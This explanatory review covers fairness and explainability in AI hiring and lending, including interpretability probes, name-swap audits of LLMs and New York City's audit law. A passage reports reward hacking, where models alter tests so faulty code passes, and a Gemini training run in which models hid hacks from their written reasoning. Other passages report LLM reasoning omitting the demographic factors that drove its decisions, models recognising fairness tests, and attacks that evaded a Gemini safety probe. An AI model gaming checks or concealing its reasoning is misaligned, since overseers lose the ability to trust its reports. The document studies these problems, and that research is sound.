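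The autoencoder did help the team find a fault in its data. Harmful and harmless prompts had different formatting, such as brackets at the end, and a probe could have learned to detect the formatting instead of the harmful content. But the team decided to put less effort into basic research on sparse autoencoders.

Other researchers had a similar experience. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, presented at a 2025 conference, reports that sparse autoencoders occasionally beat simple methods on individual datasets, but not consistently. The same researchers write in *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* that they "were initially tricked by promising results", which disappeared when they built stronger baselines.

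In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) review 138 studies and warn that a feature can be readable or useful without showing how the model works. Changing the model's answer by editing its activations doesn't prove how the model works either. In one counterexample they describe, an edit worked by sending a signal along a route that the model had not been using. Simpler methods also sometimes work better. In a test of controlling which language a model replies in, editing the activations directly scored 84.5, while editing autoencoder features scored 42.3. However, the two methods used different layers, which may explain part of the gap.

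### Probes in Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes work that led Google DeepMind to use probes in its live chatbot to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A probe reuses activations that the model already calculates, so it costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as having another language model check each request.

The table compares the probe they selected with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model, doing the same job:

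| Error | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short requests flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless short security questions flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Short attacks missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks in very long prompts missed | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks built up over several messages missed | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Attacks that an AI had disguised as stories missed | 42.5% | 20.7% |

In the paper's main results, the language model Flash has a slightly lower overall error than the probe, 2.04% against 2.64%, although parts of the paper describe the probes as better than language models. The margins of error are wide, so the two are roughly equal in accuracy, and the probe is far cheaper.

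Even a 0.7% false alarm rate is a problem at this scale. If one request in 10,000 is an attack, a million requests include 100 attacks. The probe catches about 91 of them but also flags about 7,000 harmless requests. Kramár and colleagues therefore tested letting the probe decide the clear cases and pass the uncertain ones, about 8%, to Flash. The combination had a lower error than either alone, though the margins of error overlap here too, and it cost about a fiftieth as much as using Flash for everything.

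Long prompts caused the worst failures. A simple probe that averaged its scores missed 99% of attacks in them, because a few harmful tokens made almost no difference to an average over hundreds of thousands. Training on long prompts fixed this but cost 22 times as much. The selected probe averages over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest result. Using the highest score can also cause more false alarms in long prompts, because there are more scores that could be wrongly high. One design that used the highest-scoring single tokens flagged 44% of harmless long prompts.

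As of late 2026, a probe can screen live traffic using little compute, provided a team has defined what to look for in advance and can supply examples. Sparse autoencoders are more useful when researchers don't yet know what they are looking for. Neither can reliably provide the principal reasons for a decision, which a refusal letter requires.

A probe can detect information that the model doesn't use. For example, a probe might identify an applicant's gender from a hiring model's activations even though the model ignores gender when it ranks candidates. To find out whether the model uses gender, a team has to change those activations and see whether the ranking changes. Some researchers have used such edits to try to reduce hiring bias.

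## What changes when the product runs on a large language model?

An employer that screens applications with a large language model (LLM) usually doesn't train a model on its own past hires. It sends the LLM a CV, a job advert and written instructions, and the LLM returns text. The same model may also draft the rejection email, summarise interviews and help people outside the company with unrelated tasks, such as planning a holiday. The fairness tests described so far assume a system with one task and a short list of possible answers.

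### Why the usual tests don't fit

A confusion matrix compares a model's yes-or-no predictions with actual outcomes. A written summary of a candidate contains no such prediction and has no outcome to compare it with, so the team can't calculate a false positive rate. The team has to choose something in the text to measure instead, and that choice can determine whether the model looks biased.

*Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) tested five LLMs on 2,484 CVs, each in 12 versions with the same work history, education and skills but different names, pronouns and other signs of gender and ethnicity. The LLMs estimated a salary for each version, suggested jobs and wrote a short recommendation. All five estimated higher salaries for men, by 1.0% to 2.8% on average. They suggested management jobs only slightly more often for men, so a team that tested only the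 job suggestions would have found little to worry about.

The recommendations described women as warmer and less assertive, mostly because the researchers had written words such as "empathetic" into the women's CVs and "decisive" into the men's. This wording also explains part of the salary gap. When both versions of the CV used the same descriptions, a man's name, title and pronouns still raised the salary estimate in three of four models prompted to act as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four prompted to act as a senior HR expert. Most of the models are old, and one dates from 2023.

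It can also be unclear whom a test should cover. Deng and colleagues found that practitioners struggle to say what a "fair output" would be for a generative model, or which groups it affects. If a manager asks a chatbot to draft an employee's annual review, the manager is the user, but the review affects the employee, who may never learn that a chatbot was involved. The supplier sees neither person's ethnicity and probably doesn't know that the text is a review.

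### Can a general-purpose model be fair?

*The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (Anthis, Lum and colleagues, 2024) argues that nobody can make a general-purpose model fair in the usual technical senses, even with much better measurements.

Developers can't delete protected attributes from an LLM's training data. A lender can drop a column for sex, but an LLM learns from ordinary text, which is full of references to sex, nationality and religion, and it can often infer these attributes when nobody states them. Removing them would also damage the text. In one of the paper's examples, Alice grew up in Portugal and so had an easy time in South America. If the mention of Portugal is removed, the reader can no longer guess that she visited Brazil and spoke the language.

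A model also has to treat the same attribute differently in different uses. A lender wants it to ignore sex, while a doctor asking about a drug needs it to consider whether the patient could be pregnant. A group metric describes errors in a particular population, such as a bank's applicants, but a model that serves millions of people for thousands of purposes has no obvious population to test. Anthis and colleagues cite a proof that no non-trivial model can be fair across every population it might be used with.

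Their last argument concerns products that combine several models. Suppose two screening tools each approve 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women. If they approve the same 50 men but only 10 of the same women, an employer that requires both approvals will interview 50 men and 10 women, even though each supplier can show that its own tool satisfies demographic parity.

"Impossibility" is a strong word here, because Anthis and colleagues acknowledge that they did not develop their claims mathematically and that new definitions of fairness might avoid the difficulty. Their argument is also much less of a problem for an employer with one specific use in mind. The employer can fix the instructions, test the model on its own kind of vacancy and require a yes-or-no answer. Most of the earlier metrics then apply again, along with their conflicts and missing data. Anthis and colleagues themselves recommend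 such context-specific tests. A supplier's general assurance that a model is fair is therefore nearly worthless to a buyer, but a test on the buyer's own task can still be informative.

### An audit with swapped names

The most common test of hiring models borrows a method that economists have long used on human employers. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, applied it to 14 LLMs:

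1. They collected about 6,000 real US adverts for entry-level jobs.
2. For each advert they invented four candidates and made two copies of each, one with a distinctively Black name and one with a distinctively white name. Education, work history, age and gender stayed the same.
3. They sent each copy to the model separately and told it to act as a hiring manager. It had to answer "yes" or "no" to inviting the candidate to a phone interview.
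4. They compared the answers within each of the 24,024 pairs.

Only pairs with different answers reveal anything about the gap. With GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, the white candidate alone got a "yes" in 953 pairs and the Black candidate alone in 443. The gap in interview rates is therefore:

(953 − 443) ÷ 24,024 = 2.12 percentage points

To check whether this could be luck, Gao and colleagues used McNemar's test:

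(|953 − 443| − 1)² ÷ (953 + 443) = 186

If names made no difference, a result above 3.84 would occur only about 5% of the time, so 186 rules out chance.

This design avoids the problem of missing group labels because the auditor invents the candidates and chooses their names. It also needs fairly few cases; by the standard formula for paired data, about 1,000 pairs would usually be enough to detect a gap like this one.

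But the test measures only the effect of changing the name. A model could treat every pair identically and still reject Black applicants far more often because of proxies for race, such as a sport or a university. The invented candidates also have no later job performance, so the audit can't measure false positive or false negative rates.

These are some of the results. A positive gap favours white candidates:

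| Model | Released | Gap in interview rates, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | +2.12 |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | −0.61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | −3.01 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | November 2024 | −0.16 (could be chance) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | −0.14 (could be chance) |

None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured white candidates, and nine significantly favoured Black ones. Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations, which is plausible, but their study includes only one older model.

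The average gap also understates how many decisions changed. Llama-3.1-8B gave different answers in 3,643 pairs, or 15% of them. Most of these differences cancelled out, leaving a gap of three points, but a candidate who lost an interview because of a name would still be harmed, even if another candidate gained one.

### Realistic details bring the bias back

Earlier studies had found that telling a model not to discriminate was enough to remove most bias in tests of this kind. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, repeated such tests and got the same result. They then made the prompts more like a real employer's by adding a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page.

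With details about Meta added and the same instructions against bias, the gap between Black and white candidates rose from 2 to 11 percentage points in Mistral Small 24B, an open model. Three commercial models, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Any bias that appeared favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that Meta's language about diversity was responsible, but the bias was about as large after they removed that language.

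The effects were hard to predict. The gap disappeared when the commercial models had to reason in writing before answering, but it returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The gap also depended on which of four anti-bias instructions Karvonen and Marks used, which ranged from a short reminder of the law to a detailed statement of fairness principles. In some combinations of model, context and instruction, it reached 15 points.

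An employer might easily change any of these details without thinking of it as a change to the system. If someone in HR updates the careers page or a manager asks for a shorter shortlist, the earlier test results no longer describe what the model does. The experiment was still simpler than real hiring, since most of its prompts lacked a detailed job description.

### Editing the model instead of the prompt

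Karvonen and Marks then tried to correct the models by overwriting part of their activations, whereas a probe only reads them.

They first ran each model on texts that differed in the race or gender of the person described, and averaged the activations for each group. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, u, which they scaled to length 1. They also calculated b, the point halfway between the two groups along that direction. Whenever the model reads a CV, the software changes each activation, v, to:

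v′ = v − (v · u − b) × u

The dot product v · u measures how far the activation lies along the direction. Suppose an activation has only two numbers, (4, 2), and the direction is (0.6, 0.8). The dot product is then 4 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.8 = 4. If the groups average 5 and 1 along the direction, the midpoint b is 3, so the activation lies 1 too far towards the first group. Subtracting 1 × (0.6, 0.8) gives (3.4, 1.2), which lies at 3. The method moves every CV's activation to b along this direction, whoever wrote the CV, and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged.

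This reduced the gaps to less than 2.5 points in every test, and usually to less than 1. It also worked when the only clue to race was membership of an alumni network at a historically Black college, although the researchers had found the direction using other texts. Scores on a general-knowledge test fell by between 0.1 and 3.7 points, depending on the model.

These are good results, but the method only covers attributes for which somebody has found a direction. Karvonen and Marks tested it only for race (Black and white candidates) and gender (men and women). It also requires access to the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves, so they could use it on four open models but not on GPT-4o, Claude or Gemini.

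### Newer models and the effect of the test

*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, lending and medical triage. The models rated applications one at a time, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked groups of four. None of the 36 planned comparisons between racial groups showed a statistically significant difference after a correction for the number of comparisons. In hiring, Black and white candidates' chances of making the shortlist differed by only 0.2 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance.

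The ranking tests show how an audit can produce an uninformative result. When Vohra and Ravikiran listed the same profile four times under names associated with different races, the models always returned a tie, as a perfectly fair model would. But they also tied profiles that differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. When asked what such a request was for, the models labelled it a fairness or bias test 89% of the time for both kinds of comparison. The ties therefore don't show how the models would rank candidates in real use.

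Vohra and Ravikiran disguised the test by mixing strong and weak profiles and rotating the names so that each race had each quality of profile equally often. The models' output then identified the task as a fairness test, unprompted, only 2% of the time. Being listed first raised candidates by about a tenth of a place in these rankings, roughly twice the largest racial difference, though the margins of error are too wide to be sure it was really larger. If an employer lists applicants alphabetically, this effect could create a small difference between ethnic groups, because surnames and ethnicity are related. Shuffling the list for each request would prevent that.

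Vohra and Ravikiran also added artificial biases to the data to test their method. It recovered large ones well but could not reliably distinguish the smallest from zero, so it may also have missed small real biases.

These results are encouraging, but they don't show that newer models have overcome the weakness that Karvonen and Marks found. The prompts were minimal, with no careers page and no demand for the top 10%. Rewording the instructions made no difference, but Vohra and Ravikiran tried only two rewordings, and only for hiring.

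*Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) gives another reason to test with the employer's own material. In six open models, job adverts that used assertive language lowered the scores of female candidates, and adverts that emphasised cooperation partly reversed this. However, the prompts stated each candidate's demographic group, and that label caused most of the effect. Real CVs rarely state the applicant's race, so the effect may be smaller in practice.

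### Does the written reasoning explain the answer?

Many LLMs generate written reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning may not mention everything that affected the decision. To a rejected applicant, it still looks better than a SHAP chart because it is in plain language and discusses the CV.

Karvonen and Marks checked this in cases where they knew that race or gender had made a difference. In one setting, Claude 4 Sonnet's interview rates were 10 to 11 points higher for Black candidates and for women. Changing only the demographic signal changed the decision on 63 CVs. The model's reasoning did not mention race or gender as a factor in any of those 63 cases.

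For example, a model screening CVs might reject one copy of a CV for "limited leadership experience" and accept the other for "strong technical skills", even though both remarks could be true of both copies. Someone who read only one of the explanations would find nothing wrong with it.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, found a similar problem when they put hints about the answer into exam questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, the model's reasoning usually didn't mention the hint.

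Written reasoning may be more informative when a task is too hard to do without it. Karvonen and Marks suggest this is one reason hiring is an especially bad case, since a model can judge a CV first and find a justification afterwards. An accident at Google gives this idea some support and also shows how training can make the reasoning less informative.

During training, an automated grader rewards a model for good answers. Models sometimes find a shortcut that earns the reward without doing the task, such as changing a test so that faulty code passes. Developers call this reward hacking. Dragan and Popa (2026) explain in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that Google meant to penalise shortcuts but in one case accidentally applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning as well. A model trained this way can avoid the penalty by giving up the shortcut or by no longer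 writing about it.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) reports the effect in a small training run that was not part of any released model. Cheng (2026) quotes the figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong. The model's use of words related to hacking fell by 61%, but signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26%, and the share of hacks it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the rise in unmentioned hacks.

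If hacks rose in line with those signs, 100 hacks at the start of training would have become 126 by the end. Hacks not mentioned in the model's output would have risen from about 11 to 46, while those mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Someone tracking only the vocabulary would have seen a 61% improvement while the problem got worse.

At the start of that run, though, the reasoning mentioned almost nine in ten hacks, so it was useful for finding problems. Google says this is why it avoids penalising what models write in their reasoning. A supplier of a hiring product might be tempted to make the same mistake by training a model never to mention race or gender in its reasoning. The explanations would look cleaner whether or not the decisions became fairer.

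An employer or lender legally required to give the actual reasons for a decision therefore shouldn't just copy them from the model's reasoning. As with a credit model, it can check a stated reason by changing the input and running the model again. But an LLM may answer identical requests differently, so each version of the input needs several runs.

### Depending on the supplier

Most companies that build on an LLM rent access to it over the internet. They can change the prompt and see the answer, but they can't inspect or edit the model's activations. They therefore can't use the most reliable correction that Karvonen and Marks found unless the supplier offers it.

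A company can instead download an open model and run it on its own computers. It can then edit the model's activations and keep one version for as long as it likes. But it must pay to run the model, and it still may not know what data the model was trained on. Anthis and colleagues point out that even for Llama, whose weights Meta gives away, there is little public information about the training data.

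Renting a model also limits how well outsiders can test it. Vohra and Ravikiran wanted every model to answer without written reasoning, but one service did not let them turn the reasoning off. They also set the models to give the most likely answer every time, but two services still added randomness they couldn't control. An employer that reruns a disputed decision could get a different answer even with the same CV, prompt and model name.

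Switching to a newer version can change much more. In the audit by Gao and colleagues, the racial gap changed direction between GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o-mini, so a correction designed for the older model would have made the newer one's bias worse. When Karvonen and Marks told Claude 4 Sonnet to accept only the top 10% of candidates, it rejected nearly everyone, and they had to use the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet for that part of the experiment. An employer that upgraded without testing might not have noticed the problem until it had almost no candidates to interview.

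Responsibility for a biased result is also hard to assign. A typical hiring product involves a developer that trains the model, a software company that writes the instructions and an employer that supplies the advert. The developer may find no bias with simple prompts, and the software company may find none with a sample advert, but bias could still appear when the employer adds a page about its culture. Each could honestly say that its own part passed. Anthis and colleagues want developers to share data on how people use their models so that outsiders can test realistic cases, but a developer can't foresee every advert.

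US courts are starting to deal with this question. Gao and colleagues report that a federal judge in California ruled in June 2026 that Workday, which sells screening software to employers, must face class-action claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers. The ruling doesn't decide whether the claims are true. If such claims succeed, a software company could have to pay for bias that came from a developer's update or a customer's advert.

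## Why do organisations struggle to support the work?

Three companies that share a hiring product can each assume that another has tested it, and teams within a single company can make the same mistake. Fairness tests and explanations require staff, time and the authority to delay a release, and many organisations that publish principles provide too little of all three. Deng and colleagues' review of 161 studies of people who build AI systems in industry provides the broadest evidence on the reasons.

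### What 161 studies found

Deng and colleagues started with 45 papers they already knew, searched databases in computer science and other fields, and followed citations until they found nothing new. They kept peer-reviewed studies published up to August 2025 in which researchers interviewed, surveyed or observed practitioners. Two of the studies they kept date from 2019 and 49 from 2024.

The studies show progress. Before 2023, many developers didn't see fairness or explainability as relevant to their work. In 2023, Vaast, one of the researchers in the review, again interviewed 26 practitioners first interviewed in 2020, and they thought people now took AI ethics more seriously. Early studies describe developers who discovered bias "by happenstance" or discussed it in "water cooler conversations". More recent ones describe specialised jobs, regular in-house tests and, at some companies,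 performance targets that include good documentation. Many participants in early studies had never heard of fairness toolkits, free software such as Microsoft's Fairlearn and IBM's AIF360 that calculates fairness metrics. Since 2023, more teams have used them and adapted them to their own products.

This progress may have reached specialists more than ordinary teams. One of the main studies of established testing procedures drew on interviews with AI fairness specialists. By contrast, hardly any of the 26 practitioners whom Boufaied and colleagues interviewed used a fairness metric.

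The same three obstacles come up throughout the review:

| Obstacle | Papers that report it, out of 161 |
|---|---|
| Practitioners lack knowledge or training | More than 120 |
| The company puts other AI work first | More than 120 |
| Tools and guidelines are too general for the job | More than 100 |

These counts show how common the complaints are, but not how much damage each obstacle does. Of the 161 papers, 106 used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments, so they provide little evidence on whether removing an obstacle would make a system fairer. Participants were mostly Western, and most of the studies don't focus on generative AI. Executives and procurement staff rarely appear in them, so the studies mostly cover one side of the argument over budgets. All nine of the review's authors had published papers that met its criteria, and five work at Microsoft Research. They know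 the field well, but an outsider might have questioned more of the field's assumptions.

### Tools without the knowledge to use them

A fairness toolkit takes a model's predictions, the true outcomes and a column of group labels, and calculates the metrics the user selects. The user has to work out which metric suits the decision. In a 2022 study that Deng also led, researchers watched practitioners try out toolkits. Some identified sex as a sensitive attribute and tried to fix bias by removing or ignoring it, which leaves in place any other features that act as proxies for sex.

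Another study in the review, led by Balayn in 2023, found that many practitioners ran every metric in the toolkit without understanding them, then used the ones they picked to justify calling the model fair. The model in the earlier lending example had equal precision and miss rates for both groups, so a team could call it fair by truthfully reporting only those two results. Somebody who knew why the lender cared about fairness would also ask about false positives.

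Specialists also struggle to explain their work to each other. Data scientists often have no training in presenting a fairness test or a SHAP chart to managers, while product managers and compliance staff often can't turn a policy into instructions for engineers. In several studies, user-experience researchers and programme managers took on the job of translating between the two groups.

Training won't help much if the tool covers the wrong part of the job. Most toolkits check a finished model's predictions, but practitioners also want help with choosing data, writing instructions for the people who label it, and designing features. Teams that build chatbots need to test whole conversations, which libraries designed for yes-or-no predictions can't do. In a 2024 survey of more than 1,000 senior executives in the US and Europe, organisations had trouble applying guidelines from large technology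 companies, largely because the guidelines didn't match the stages of development.

Nineteen of the 161 papers propose solutions for a particular application, field or stage of development. For example, researchers worked with ten practitioners to design Farsight, which helps people identify possible harms while they are still writing prompts for a prototype. Such tools fit daily work better, but a company has to give people time to help design them.

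### How the work ends up late

In 2019, Holstein and colleagues interviewed 35 practitioners and surveyed another 267. They found that teams often learned about unfairness only when somebody outside the company complained. The product was usually in use by then, and the team had to work out whether the complaint was about a single mistake or a general fault.

Deadlines help explain why nobody checks for bias earlier. Suppose a lender plans twelve weeks for a new model: four to prepare the data, five to build the model and three to test it, with two of those three for fairness. If the first two stages each run a week late and the launch date doesn't move, one week remains for all the testing. The team still has time to change the approval threshold, but not to collect records from people missing from the data. Participants in two recent studies said unreasonable time limits had restricted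 them to superficial checks for bias.

Targets for individual teams make this worse. *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality*, a 2021 study led by Bogdana Rakova and based on 26 interviews, found that many organisations acted only under outside pressure, such as press coverage, and that the incentives of individuals, teams and the company often conflicted. If a fairness correction lowers a lending model's accuracy by half a percentage point, it counts against a data scientist whose target is accuracy. The correction may help applicants and spare the legal department a lawsuit, but neither benefit counts in the data scientist's performance review.

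Rakova and her co-authors also found that the work goes undone when nobody knows whose job it is. At a lender, the data team might expect the modellers to compare groups, while the modellers expect compliance to do it. Compliance then receives a report with no group figures and may not know to ask for them. Information can also get lost between teams. The contract workers who label training data sometimes notice that their instructions are biased, but the studies found they have few ways to tell the developers. Using outside suppliers adds more of these hand-offs.

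People in different roles can also receive incompatible instructions. In 2023, Varanasi and Goyal published interviews with 23 people at ten organisations who had to release AI products while upholding responsible-AI principles. They found that rules from management and initiatives from staff both placed burdens on particular roles, and that conflicts between principles added to those burdens. For example, a privacy officer might tell an engineer to delete applicants' ethnicity data as soon as a test ends, while a fairness analyst asks the engineer to keep it for testing the next version. Both requests are reasonable, but the engineer can't settle the conflict alone.

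### Understaffing and burnout

In many of the studies, practitioners describe responsible-AI teams as severely understaffed, even where companies have created specialist jobs. Companies assign engineers who could test for fairness to model development first, and design and policy jobs are often insecure. Startups struggle more than large companies because they may have no specialist and must release products quickly to survive.

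Suppose a company has three specialists who review every release from 40 product teams, and each team releases a new version every quarter. That makes 160 reviews a year. If each specialist works 220 days a year, they have about four days for each review, including meetings and paperwork. If the teams switch to monthly releases, that falls to less than a day and a half.

Deng and colleagues report that staff shortages are a major cause of burnout in this work. People take on tasks outside their official roles to keep the work going, then find they can't do it as well as they want. Some of their colleagues move to better-resourced projects, which presumably leaves more work for those who stay. The evidence comes mostly from people's own accounts, so it doesn't show whether burnout is more common here than among other engineers with tight deadlines. But the accounts are consistent, and they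 explain why a mandatory review can become just filling in a form.

Practitioners try to persuade management that the work can take less effort than managers fear, that it protects profits and reputation in the long run, that customers want it, or that regulators will require it. Appeals to reputation can backfire, because a company that wants a better image may be satisfied with a published toolkit or statement. Customer demand is more specific, and in two studies explainability gained support within companies once customers visibly asked for it.

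Regulation is often an effective argument for supporting this work because large companies already have legal departments and compliance budgets. Privacy came first in all four papers that compared practitioners' priorities. Deng and colleagues link this to existing privacy laws, although privacy may also be easier to turn into rules than fairness. But legal pressure has limits. Studies in finance, healthcare and human resources found that organisations often formally required fairness testing but rarely assigned people with the expertise to do it.

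### New York City's compulsory audits

New York City's Local Law 144 is a more direct test of what happens when the law requires this work. It applies to automated employment decision tools, meaning software that uses machine learning or similar methods to "substantially assist or replace" human judgment in hiring or promotion. Enforcement began on July 5, 2023, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *DCWP AEDT FAQ*.

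An employer that uses such a tool must hire an independent auditor every year and post the results on its website. The auditor calculates how often the tool selects members of each racial and gender group, or gives them high scores, then divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate to get an impact ratio. The employer must also notify candidates that it uses the tool. Penalties run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

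The law requires the employer only to publish the figures, not to achieve a fair result. It also doesn't generally entitle candidates to be assessed by a person, though some summaries suggest it does. *Null Compliance* (2024), the most detailed study of how employers responded, explains that the law was meant to work through publicity. Job seekers could avoid biased tools, and employers and suppliers would want to offer better ones.

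For the study, 155 students searched for audits and notices from 391 employers in autumn 2023, spending up to half an hour on each. The final count was 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The students mostly searched the sites of employers that hire graduates of their university, and they couldn't see notices sent only to applicants. The sampling list also included employers already known to have posted an audit, so the share of comparable employers that had posted an audit may be lower than the 5% in the sample.

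Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law applies to them, so the missing audits don't prove that they broke it. The law covers a tool if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer needs an audit if a tool's score counts for 40% of a decision and two other factors count for 30% each, but may not need one if the same tool's score counts for 30% and an interview for 40%. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One company had stopped using such tools for jobs in the city to comply.

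*Null Compliance* also found that only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below it. Some of these auditors had clients that paid for a required audit and then didn't publish it. A poor result could help the federal government or a rejected candidate sue the employer, which could cost much more than the city's penalty of $1,500 a day, or at most $547,500 a year, for one violation. The published audits are therefore a poor guide to how fair hiring software is in general.

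Published results can also hide a problem because of how auditors combine data. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) points out that the city's guidance doesn't distinguish ratios for individual jobs from ratios for all jobs together, and that its example appears to merge data from several employers. With invented figures for two jobs, merging could have this effect:

| | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio for women |
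|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 120 of 200 = 60% | 135 of 300 = 45% | 0.75 |
| Job 2 | 60 of 300 = 20% | 30 of 200 = 15% | 0.75 |
| Both jobs | 180 of 500 = 36% | 165 of 500 = 33% | 0.92 |

Women do worse in both jobs, but the combined ratio is well above 0.8 because more of them applied for the job where more candidates succeeded. Auditors may also leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data. Employers omitted a fifth of the impact ratios for this reason, mostly those for Indigenous groups.

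### An agency that waited for complaints

The New York State Comptroller audited New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law in December 2025 and called it "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes the findings. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied on complaints, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. The department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations in the same set.

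A rejected candidate is also unlikely to know that a tool scored them, or that the law might cover it, so the lack of complaints is little evidence of whether employers comply. Sources disagree on whether the department can investigate without a complaint. *Null Compliance* says the law gives it no such power, but Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report the Comptroller's finding that it could act on its own but rarely did. Timko and Schmidt work for a firm that sells these audits and would gain from stricter enforcement.

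The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and lacked resources. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to improve how it handles complaints and reviews published audits, but declined to study why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations that didn't depend on complaints. Staff shortages had limited the department's oversight of companies, as they limit fairness work within companies.

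The department has since gained more staff, more money and a commissioner, Sam Levine, with a record of aggressive enforcement. In *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), WilmerHale expects tougher investigations and advises companies to list their hiring tools. It also describes many other targets, including hidden fees and subscriptions that are hard to cancel, so hiring audits will have to compete for attention. New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect employees.

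New York let employers decide whether they were covered, gave those with bad results a reason to hide them, and hardly checked compliance, so its experience doesn't show that legal compulsion fails in general. But a stricter audit law could produce what Deng and colleagues call symbolic compliance, in which a company sets up committees and paperwork without changing its decisions. Research on US anti-discrimination law found that employers built up personnel departments and procedures, and courts sometimes accepted these as evidence of good conduct even when little else had changed. Deng and colleagues suggest requiring companies to justify their trade-offs and show what they did about the risks they found.

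### Is there really a gap between principle and practice?

Many researchers describe these difficulties as a gap between principles and practice. In *Principles to Practices for Responsible AI*, Schiff, Rakova and colleagues (2020) offered five explanations for the gap, including divisions between disciplines and an excess of tools. They recommended broad, repeated assessments of a system's impact, in which the people it affects take part.

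Ruster and Davis (2025), in *The Gaps that Never Were*, object to the metaphor of a gap between principles and practices. The metaphor makes a bridge the obvious remedy, but the field has produced many toolkits, guidelines and frameworks without solving the problem. They argue that the metaphor assumes that principles and practices are separate, that work runs in a straight line from one to the other, and that neither changes. At the three startups they studied, staff worked on principles and practices together, went back and forth between them, and changed their values as circumstances changed.

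Another startup, described in the University of Helsinki's *The Narrowing of Values*, began with a list of principles that included fairness and transparency, but the list did not determine what the team should do. The team had to search for a principle it could act on, and chose transparency because it seemed to make the others possible. It then had to decide what transparency would mean in practice, and settled on a public register.

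People can also share a goal and still disagree about what it requires. Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026), in *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, interviewed 14 people involved with AI systems for fighting human trafficking, including police, researchers, companies and groups that support survivors. Developers treat some features of online escort adverts as signs of trafficking, but these features also appear in adverts for consensual sex work. A police officer might see a false alarm as an unsuccessful lead, while a support worker might worry about what a police visit does to someone who didn't need help. Choosing which features count as evidence partly determines who will be harmed by mistakes, even though it may look like a technical task. Amsterdam's label "investigation-worthy" raised the same difficulty.

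These criticisms are persuasive about organisations that are already trying to put their principles into practice. The three startups were working on their principles, and Do-Ngoc and Carmel chose a field in which people are committed to a social purpose. The criticisms are less convincing about a team that drops fairness from its plans because the deadline is close. "Gap" describes that team's situation well enough, because the team isn't developing a new understanding of the principle.

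The disagreement matters because it affects what an organisation should pay for. If staff know what fairness requires and lack only a way to calculate it, a better toolkit may be enough. If they have to work out what it requires as they go, they need time to discuss it with colleagues and the people affected, and someone who can change the requirement. Ruster (2025) leans towards the second view in *Responsible AI Practices*, a literature review. The barriers Ruster identifies include the belief that technology is neutral, the division of work into modules that each team treats as its only responsibility, and a lack of power to act. A better toolkit wouldn't fix the last of these, because it can't give a data scientist the authority to postpone a launch.

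## Why does the same work have to be done again?

A lender that has found the staff, data and authority to fix its model may have to repeat much of the work a year later. Galinkin (2022), in *Towards a Responsible AI Development Lifecycle*, writes that attempts to solve these problems in production "often feel Sisyphean". Some of the repetition is unavoidable because applicants, models and laws change. The rest comes from how a company organises the work, and the company can avoid much of it.

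### When the population changes

Fairness drift is a change over time in how well a model works for one group compared with another. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, looked for it in 1.74 million operations on US military veterans. They trained models on records from 2013 to predict which patients would die, return to hospital unexpectedly or develop pneumonia within 30 days of surgery, then tested the models on every quarter from 2014 to 2023. They left one copy of each model unchanged and used software to recalibrate the other whenever its predicted risks drifted too far from the real rates among all patients. The software recalibrated the model for deaths twice, the one for pneumonia four times and the one for readmissions six times.

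| Gap in accuracy | Original model | Model with updates |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men, readmission | Widened | Returned almost to its starting size |
| Women and men, death | Widened | Widened less |
| Women and men, pneumonia | Widened | Widened about as much |
| Black and white patients, pneumonia | Widened | Updates did not close it |

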